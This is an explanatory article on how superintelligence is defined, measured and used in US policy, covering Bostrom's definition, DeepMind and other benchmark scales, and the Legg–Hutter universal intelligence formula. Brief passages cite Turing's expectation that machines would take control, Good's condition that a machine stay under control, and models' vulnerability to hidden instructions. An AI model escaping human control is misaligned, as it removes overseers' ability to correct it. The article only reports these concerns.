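# Superintelligence as a subject of research and as a target of national policy

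## What superintelligence means and how governments use the word

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would far exceed human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, including mathematics, engineering, persuasion, long-range planning and judging which problems are worth working on. No existing system fits this description, although the best ones now outperform specialists at a growing number of tasks. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly by a few mathematicians, philosophers and novelists. Large companies began to state it as a goal in about 2024. In 2025 and 2026 the word appeared in bills and official orders in the United States, where it now has several uses that are easy to confuse.

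### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

Most accounts start with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. In a 1965 article, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than the one people had built. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the passage in full. The passage does not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and much of the later dispute is about these questions.

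Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later sources sometimes omit this condition. A page of quotations, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, prints the sentence without it, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) leaves it out of its paraphrase. Without it, Good seems to promise only benefits. Good's 1965 article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so it contains both an argument for hurrying and a concern about control. Good also thought that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

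Concern about superintelligence predates the definition of the term. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing added that the species would feel humbled even if it could keep the machines subservient by switching off the power. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he went further elsewhere that year and wrote that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

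"Superintelligence" became the standard word largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used it for an intellect that would easily outperform the most gifted people at almost everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that is only very fast at arithmetic would not qualify. Most later writers repeat the wording of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...".

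Bostrom deliberately left physical form and consciousness open in both versions of the definition. The 1998 paper allows a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and only the "artificial" in ASI narrows the idea to machines. Bostrom granted in 2014 that whether a superintelligence has experiences might matter greatly for some moral questions, but his book was about what would cause a superintelligence to exist and what would happen afterwards. Because the definition is about performance, a system with no inner life could qualify, and consciousness would not qualify a machine of ordinary ability. An argument that computers can never feel or understand anything, even if it succeeds, would therefore not rule out superintelligence in this sense.

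Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The exclusion is slightly awkward because an organisation is also the most obvious example of something more capable than a person, and a team at Google DeepMind has since set its threshold for ASI above large groups of human experts.

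### Narrow systems, AGI and ASI

Narrow superhuman systems, which are better than any human at one kind of task, get confused with superintelligence. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could only play chess. AlphaZero, a later Google DeepMind program, is a little less narrow because it reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Erler and Müller, following Bostrom, call both systems "domain-specific" superintelligences. This usage can mislead, because it lets someone say truthfully that superintelligence arrived in 1997. In *From AGI to ASI*, the report from the DeepMind team, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) exclude all such systems, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These systems lack breadth, and becoming more skilled at a single task would not change that.

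Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is similarly broad but more capable. At a drug company, an AGI could do the job of a typical desk worker in any department, while an ASI would far outperform the company's best chemists, patent lawyers and negotiators.

Some writers include more than ability in their definitions of superintelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes ASI as surpassing people in virtually all domains and adds that it can potentially set its own goals. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reasonably complain that the literature uses AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, and they reserve "ultraintelligence" for a system able to improve its own architecture. This differs slightly from Good's usage, because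 he inferred the power to design better machines from his definition rather than making it a separate requirement. It seems safer to define superintelligence by ability alone, without requiring goal-setting or self-modification. A highly capable system could do nothing until somebody gave it a task, and a policy meant for self-directed machines might not cover it.

Real systems also do not advance through these levels one at a time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites a framework that scores AI on ten cognitive domains. Models like ChatGPT score high on reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, and low on long-term memory storage and speed. Researchers call this uneven ability profile "jagged". In 2025 El Louadi and Ben Romdhane classed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as a form of narrow AI, but that classification is now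 hard to defend. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems had done by 2026, including constructing a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Such systems are not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They expect the first true AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because AI's weakest abilities will be the last to reach human level. If so, there may be no identifiable moment at which AI is simply "at human level".

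*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, objects that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension on which every agent has a place, without discussing intelligence at any length. The objection is weaker against Bostrom's wording, because an intellect that is far ahead in virtually every domain is superintelligent however one weighs the domains. The weighting does matter for systems that are far ahead in most domains and behind in several, which is the kind that companies are building.

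### From speculative papers to company aims

Early writing on superintelligence rested on very little engineering. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument but objected that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Bostrom's 1998 paper tried to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, mostly from hardware calculations. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with some 5,000 connections each. At a hundred signals a second and five bits a signal, that is roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, though an estimate scaled up from the human retina gave only 10<sup>14</sup>. Bostrom projected that supercomputers would pass the higher number between about 2015 and 2024, and outlined a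 case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century. The hardware forecast held up well, since the fastest machines had passed 10<sup>17</sup> by 2018. Today's leading models did not come from imitating the workings of the brain, the software route that the paper discussed at most length.

A survey paper that Bostrom wrote with Vincent Müller in the mid-2010s, reissued online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), describes general AI as having become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most AI research, which had turned to specific scientific and engineering problems. Genewein and colleagues, who work at one of the largest AI laboratories, say that over the last decade human-level AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the biggest AI organisations.

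OpenAI, Meta and other companies first declared AGI as their aim, then began to name the step beyond it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence as its only product. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Meta gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in the middle of that year, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November. These firms do not all mean what Bostrom meant by the word. Mark Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is an assistant that helps each user pursue their own goals, which sounds more like a product than an intellect that far surpasses humanity. A laboratory's name suggests what the company wants investors and recruits to believe it is attempting, but is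 weak evidence of how close the company is to achieving it.

Legislators and officials followed within a year or so. A bill on testing advanced AI, introduced by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, defined artificial superintelligence. By September 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was presenting the US approach to the technology at the United Nations Security Council, and the White House was about to change what its agencies called it.

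### Label, goal and limit

Governments use the word in three ways: as a label, a goal or a limit. As a label, it means AI in general. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Superintelligence is a goal when a state sets out to build it or to reach it first. A commission that advises the US Congress on China came close to this use in November 2024, when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach "AGI", which it described as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. Superintelligence is a limit when a state forbids it or makes it the threshold at which rules begin to apply, as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and Congress has not passed.

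Confusing these meanings leads to mistakes in both directions. The executive order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies it covers, even though it sounds like the announcement of a race, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a client alert of October 2026. "Super intelligence" in the order means what an existing statute calls AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define, which would include a bank's fraud filter. The president had already used that definition for plain "AI" in an order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). A foreign analyst who counted mentions of superintelligence in American documents would see a sharp rise in the autumn of 2026, but could not infer from it what anybody in Washington was building. Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super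 Intelligence'*, an explainer for the news site Defense One, that the new name was already a term of art, which makes the two meanings easy to confuse.

A government may have a superintelligence programme even if it doesn't use the word. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort whose stated purpose is to use AI for scientific discovery. The text of the order, in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), places the country in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. It would be a stretch to call the mission a superintelligence project, but a state that wanted one could pay for the computers, data and researchers under a similar heading.

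The uses also differ in how precise a definition they need. A label needs almost no definition, because everyone can point to the same software. A goal needs a definition clear enough for the people spending the money to tell whether they are making progress, and preferably whether they have reached it. A limit needs the most precise definition, because an official has to be able to say whether a particular system, perhaps one that a company has only planned, exceeds it, and the company has to be able to work that out beforehand.

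The concept of superintelligence could be clear enough to study but not clear enough, or wise enough, to guide national policy. Economists have studied poverty productively for a century under rival definitions, while a benefits office needs a single income figure and a reason for choosing it.

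## Defining superintelligence by comparison with people

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Anyone who applies this definition to a particular system must decide what the wording leaves open: which tasks count, which people the machine must beat (the median adult, the best individual or an organised group), by how large a margin, and whether it must win at every task or only on average.

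Whether a chess program counts as "better than humans at chess" depends on which humans it is compared with and how large its advantage must be. Programs could beat the median adult decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won that match by a single point, while a modern program would hardly ever lose a game to a person. All of these programs were better than humans in some sense, and chess is an easy case because it is a single task with undisputed scoring.

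*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to defining machine intelligence by comparison with people. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine abilities. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" on which no theory can rest. That seems right, but sociological comparisons can still be useful. An exam percentile, for example, is meaningful if we know who sat the exam. Much of the disagreement between definitions of superintelligence comes from choosing different tasks and different groups of people for the comparison.

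### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, quotes the example of a human brain copied into software. At ten thousand times normal speed, the copy could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, because five hours would equal nearly six years of thinking. At a million times normal speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

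Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, as quoted in the wiki entry *Collective superintelligence*, is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Adding members or organising them better would improve such a system, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter.

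A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it thinks no faster than they do. Bostrom's evidence that quality matters is that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills no other animal has, although they belong to no large civilisation. Much of the human advantage must therefore lie in the design of the brain.

Quality superintelligence differs from speed superintelligence in practice, though arguably not in principle. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out by hand the steps of any computer program, including a superintelligent one, and so solve whatever it can solve. But at one step a second, a clerk would take about three billion years to reproduce one second's work by a machine that performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and would not need to understand any of it.

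The collective form is harder to define because large groups of people already exist. Companies come closest to it, according to the introductory site AISafety.info, but Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than any present human group. His 1998 paper excluded companies because they are not intellects, but under his 2014 wording a group can qualify, and today's companies fail only because they are not powerful enough.

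A million copies of an average mind might qualify as a superintelligence, depending on the work. Bostrom notes that collectives excel at problems that divide into parts that members can solve in parallel and check separately. A million average minds could quickly read every contract in a country, but it is much less clear that they could find a proof that none of them could follow. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question for which kinds of problem a large group of human-level AIs can become much more intelligent than its members.

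The copies would also have advantages over a million people. Genewein and colleagues list six properties of digital minds that become more valuable as computing power grows:

- They can take in and produce information faster. Current language models can already read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, either by speeding up each step or by running more steps in parallel.
- They can hold far more in working memory, and memorise far more.
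- They can move from one computer to another, perhaps while running.
- They can make exact copies of themselves, including everything the original has learned.
- They can share experience directly. Identical copies can even pool the numerical adjustments by which they learn.

A company spends years hiring and training people, who then have to explain things to one another. A group of copies of an AI system could skip most of that. But the list supports the speed and collective forms of superintelligence better than the quality form. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that people develop deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can absorb all the raw data at once may never need to develop them. Genewein and colleagues also grant that analogue hardware could in principle use less energy.

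### Which people, and by how much

The best-known scale comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It sorts systems by performance and generality. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of humans. They call a system that does this at one task, such as AlphaFold, a superhuman narrow AI, and one that does it across a wide range of non-physical tasks an artificial superintelligence.

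The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so the scale compares a program's English prose with that of fluent, literate adults. This makes the top level demanding. A machine at that level must outperform the best chemist at chemistry, the best translator at translation, and so on for nearly every skill, and no living person combines all those abilities. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that a system at expert level in a broad range of fields, and above it in none, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

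In another respect, the top level is lenient, because it doesn't specify how far a machine must surpass people. A machine that narrowly beat each field's champion would count as superintelligent, though it would hardly "greatly exceed" people in Bostrom's sense. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) sets an even more lenient standard for a "superhuman" system. The system must outperform the human player in at least one game and do no worse in any other, so it could qualify while drawing in all but one, provided that experts do not judge its play below average.

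*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets a margin in statistical terms. For each family of tasks, it subtracts the average quality of a group of experts from the AI's average and divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference could be due to chance. To count as a superintelligence, an AI must score about 2 or more in every family and meet other conditions, such as sustained self-improvement. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the test can show that a lead is real even when the lead is tiny. With 10,000 tasks in a family, an average lead of one-fiftieth of a standard deviation would be enough.

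Beating "100% of humans" is also impractical to test, because nobody can test everyone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and seeing where the AI ranks among them. Its highest profile is the 99th percentile on every faculty, partly because the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. The sample also differs from that of the *Levels of AGI* scale. Among adults with a secondary education, the top 1% at mathematics would include many engineers and teachers, few of whom would be in the top 1% of mathematicians.

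Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, set a far higher bar by comparing the machine with organised groups. On virtually all tasks of human interest, their ASI would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural artefacts (such as textbooks) available in 2010. It would also have to work perhaps ten or more times faster than the group. If the group had 20,000 members, the machine would have about a year to improve on 200,000 person-years of expert work. For tasks where a group has no advantage over an individual, such as a game of chess, they compare the ASI with the group's best member.

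The definition limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools let people do more, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise rise with every invention. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Experts with only 2010 technology could not do this within ten years.

Other researchers handle tools differently. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, leaves open whether the people in the comparison should have tools, and suggests that the answer may vary by task. For example, a self-driving car's safety should be judged against a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Burnell and colleagues would test people and machines under the same conditions, including the same access to tools, but would count an AI's built-in tools as part of the AI. They admit that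 this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Erler and Müller make a distinction that this approach lacks, between a person's own ability and the results they get with a tool. A calculator takes over the reasoning, so its owner's mathematical ability stays the same.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative that needs no date. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. They reject it for two reasons. It may be much harder to meet, because people might go on adding something useful long after machines had passed them. The name could also mislead, because people would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile. However, a tester could run this comparison. Their own definition would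 require recruiting tens of thousands of experts and taking away everything invented since 2010, which nobody can do, and they concede that it would make a completely impractical benchmark.

### Which tasks, and how to combine them

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from statistical studies of which test results tend to go together. It leaves out physical abilities and scores ten domains, each worth 10 points.

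GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge and 7 for reasoning about new problems. It got 6 for hearing and 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it had learned. It scored 3 for speed, the same as GPT-4. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories and earned none of the 4 points available for not making things up. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used these figures in November 2026, when GPT-5 was more than a year old.

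This framework cannot measure superintelligence, because the scale stops at 100%. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a successor that settled a famous conjecture could not score higher in that area. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this limit because they want to measure what one highly proficient person can do, and they explicitly exclude the combined skills of all educated people. They use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

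The framework is more useful for showing what an average can hide. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

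The s values are the domain scores, and p controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p approaches minus infinity only the lowest score counts. With Fourati's slightly different figures, GPT-5 scores 58% at p = 1, 16% at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and zero at p = −1 (the harmonic mean).

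The 16% depends on how the calculation treats a zero score. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth. Replacing it with one hundredth gives about 39%. Fourati's preferred summary averages over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He points out that these are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests, but a few matching numbers are weak support for a formula. Still, whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to human level or nowhere near it depends on whether strength in mathematics can compensate for an inability to retain memories.

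The score also depends on which domains are chosen. Burnell and colleagues also use ten, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They treat speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. A highly capable but slow system could therefore lose up to ten points under the other scheme but none under theirs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests borrowed from psychology. The underlying theory fixes the broad domains, but whoever runs the test still has to decide how to adapt it to a machine and weight the results.

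Morris and colleagues, in *Levels of AGI*, decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general. They expect the figure to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also want the list of tasks to keep growing, because no list could cover everything a general intelligence can do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five levels of breadth, with success across most human cognitive domains one level below success across all of them. The distinction matters for superintelligence because a machine could stay at the lower level for a long time.

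### How uneven the best models are

An ability profile is uneven, or "jagged", only by comparison with something. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people in general, because individual people are uneven too. For each task, it takes the model's score, subtracts the human average and divides by the human standard deviation. Its jaggedness index measures how widely the results are spread.

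In their two-task example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average human contestant in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the human averages. The index fell to 0.91, mostly because the newer model did better on the puzzles. Two tasks are too few to show how uneven either model is, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration.

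A system that beat people by the same amount at everything would have an index of zero. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence's abilities could vary widely as long as even the weakest were far above human level. The index wouldn't capture some of this variation, because the example cuts off all scores at three standard deviations, or roughly the top 0.1% of people.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) took a broader set of measurements and found that the models it tested had similar strengths and weaknesses. Language, factual memory and social understanding were among their strongest abilities. Planning and object permanence were among the weakest. Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, which human infants acquire long before they can talk.

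The best systems of late 2026 do work that very few people could do. Genewein and colleagues cite a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. They also cite nearly a thousand flaws found in the core of the Linux operating system that could let an ordinary user take control of a machine. A third example is a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them written so that a computer can check each step.

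The weaknesses have shrunk with each generation but not disappeared. Genewein and colleagues still list invented facts, vulnerability to instructions hidden in the text a model reads, and difficulty learning continually from experience. They attribute the invented facts to training text that does not label how uncertain each statement is, so a model can present a guess as a fact. This fault is surprising in systems that can prove open conjectures, because a mathematician who presented guesses as facts would soon lose her colleagues' trust.

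### The same cases under each definition

| Case | Bostrom (2014) | Morris and colleagues, top level | Hendrycks and colleagues, full score | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No: superhuman but narrow | No | No |
| An AI as capable as a large company | No, by his wording for collectives | Possibly | Possibly, but this means AGI | No: it only equals the yardstick |
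| A million copies of an average mind | If they far outstrip existing groups | If they beat the best individuals | Copying adds little | If they beat the expert groups |
| People with AI tools as the yardstick | Not settled | May depend on the task | Left to the tester | No: 2010 technology only |
| A late-2026 model that can prove an open conjecture but guesses at facts | No | No | No | No |

Under any of these definitions, AlphaFold is not a superintelligence, because it can do little besides predict the shapes of proteins. At that task it may well meet even DeepMind's standard, since the experts it is compared with would have to use the methods of 2010.

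The definitions differ most over an AI with the abilities of a large company. *Levels of AGI* puts a real company under "No AI" because it relies on human workers, but an AI with the same abilities could reach the top level if it beat the best individual at nearly every task. Genewein and colleagues would not call that AI superintelligent, because it would only match their comparison group, which is about the size of a large corporation.

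Both DeepMind teams judge a group by its results, however many minds the system contains, and Genewein and colleagues say that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances. The million copies would therefore be judged on whether they can do the work that cannot be divided among them. Hendrycks and colleagues test individual ability, so the number of copies is nearly irrelevant to them.

All four definitions exclude the late-2026 model, but they give very different weight to its strengths and weaknesses. Under *A Definition of AGI*, the proof adds nothing to a mathematics score that is already full, and guessing lowers the total by at most 4 points out of 100, so a model that was perfect in every other way would score 96%. By DeepMind's standard, the proof counts in the model's favour, but it does not show that the model would beat tens of thousands of experts who spent ten years on the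 same conjecture. The guessing counts heavily against it, because experts with a library would look up what they did not know, and factual reliability matters in almost every kind of work.

### Whether there is a quantity to exceed

A more basic objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Calling a machine superintelligent means that it has more intelligence than people, which requires a scale for comparing them. According to the objection, machines have many separate abilities that rise and fall independently, with no common scale, so "more intelligent than humans" would be a meaningless description of a machine.

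The idea of a common scale has some support when applied to people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as Fourati notes, and Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory places a general factor above the separate abilities. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage do not fit this pattern. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers an explanation that does not rely on general intelligence. Training makes a limited number of adjustments to a model, and these go mostly to the abilities that the training rewards, so progress on one ability can come at the expense of another unless the two share some underlying structure.

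Hendrycks and colleagues, however, cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI abilities correlate closely with the computing power used in training. This suggests that something like a general factor separates stronger models from weaker ones, but it does not show how any of them compare with people. Models could improve at every task together and still be better than professors at algebra but worse than toddlers at keeping track of a hidden toy.

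The usual reply is that defining superintelligence doesn't require such a quantity, because only performance on tasks matters. Morris and colleagues make this their first principle in *Levels of AGI*, and Burnell and colleagues likewise consider what a system accomplishes, not how. The reply works well when one side is better at every task. An athlete who beats a rival in all ten events of a decathlon is the better decathlete under any scoring table. Similarly, a machine that far outperformed people at every task would be superintelligent whether or not intelligence is a single quantity.

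But once each athlete wins some events, comparing them requires the scoring table, and someone also has to choose the events. In their work on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues mention an American catalogue of 232 work activities and a European one of about 14,000 skills. A machine could dominate one list while failing at many items on the other. Bostrom refers to "domains of interest" without specifying whose interest counts. Genewein and colleagues avoid choosing among tasks by using a mathematical measure that averages over all computable tasks, though they use it as a guide and do not calculate a score.

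The reply therefore supports the idea of superintelligence but not every claim that a particular machine has achieved it. A machine is more likely to outperform people at most tasks and do worse at a few, and whether it counts as superintelligent then depends on how much those few matter. They may matter very little to its effects on the world. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can attack power grids and financial systems and one that can carry out all of AI research without human help. Either could have these abilities and still be worse than people at some tasks, such as remembering past conversations.

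## Defining intelligence mathematically

When a machine beats people at some tasks and loses to them at others, deciding which is more intelligent requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to derive both from the theory of computation, without reference to human abilities. They condensed definitions from psychologists into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned it into a formula, the universal intelligence score. Nearly two decades later, both men joined Genewein and colleagues in defining ASI informally, with this score as background.

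A mathematical definition of intelligence can still refer to people. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies Good's definition to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so compares machines with people. The universal intelligence score, by contrast, is defined without reference to humans.

### Building the score

In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice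 and change the guess. The player doesn't need to be told the goal, because the rewards define it.

The value, V, is the total reward that an agent can expect from an environment. Which agent earns more can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose a steady agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while an explorer averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a time horizon, Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V also lies between 0 and 1. The environment's own reward scheme then determines how much early success matters.

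The complexity, K, of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition needs a fixed "reference machine", a computer that can run any program.

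There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give each one a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

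The universal intelligence of an agent π is then:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

For every environment μ that a computer could simulate, the formula multiplies the agent's expected reward by the environment's weight, then adds up the results. The weights sum to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it excels in a single complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. It would do better still if it remembered the last two rounds, and even better if it planned two rewards ahead. It could then learn to climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down, even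 though the climb itself brings none.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting those environments by simplicity. The weights amount to an assumption about which worlds an agent is likely to face, and nothing in the mathematics shows that ours is one of the simple ones. They also reflect complexity rather than difficulty. Legg and Hutter point out that an intricate environment is easy if it gives the full reward for every action. A very short program can pose a very hard problem, such as factoring larger and larger numbers.

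### A worked example

Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.291, and agent B scores about 0.269. A is therefore the more intelligent agent, although B does better in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average (0.8 against 0.5). A's advantage comes entirely from X, the simplest environment.

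The scores depend on the reference machine, much as a program's length depends on the programming language. A chess program might take one line in a language with a built-in chess library. Another reference machine could likewise describe Z in 2 bits and need 5 for X. The agents would behave exactly as before and earn the same rewards, but A would now score about 0.116 and B about 0.378, so B would rank as much more intelligent.

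### How much depends on the reference machine

Theorists had some reason to think the choice of universal machine was harmless. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first receives a translator, so changing machines alters any complexity by at most the translator's length. That is good enough for prediction, because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, explains, a system predicting a sequence by Occam's razor makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes when the machine changes. In the universal intelligence score, however, a change of a few bits in an environment's complexity multiplies or divides its weight. Three bits gave a factor of eight in the example above, and a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

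Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that choosing a different reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly the measure can fail otherwise, and called the score "entirely subjective".

One construction needs only a single environment, in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. Whoever sets the weights can give this environment 0.999 of the total, so that every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. They can also choose which action is rewarded, and so can give any particular agent a score below 0.001.

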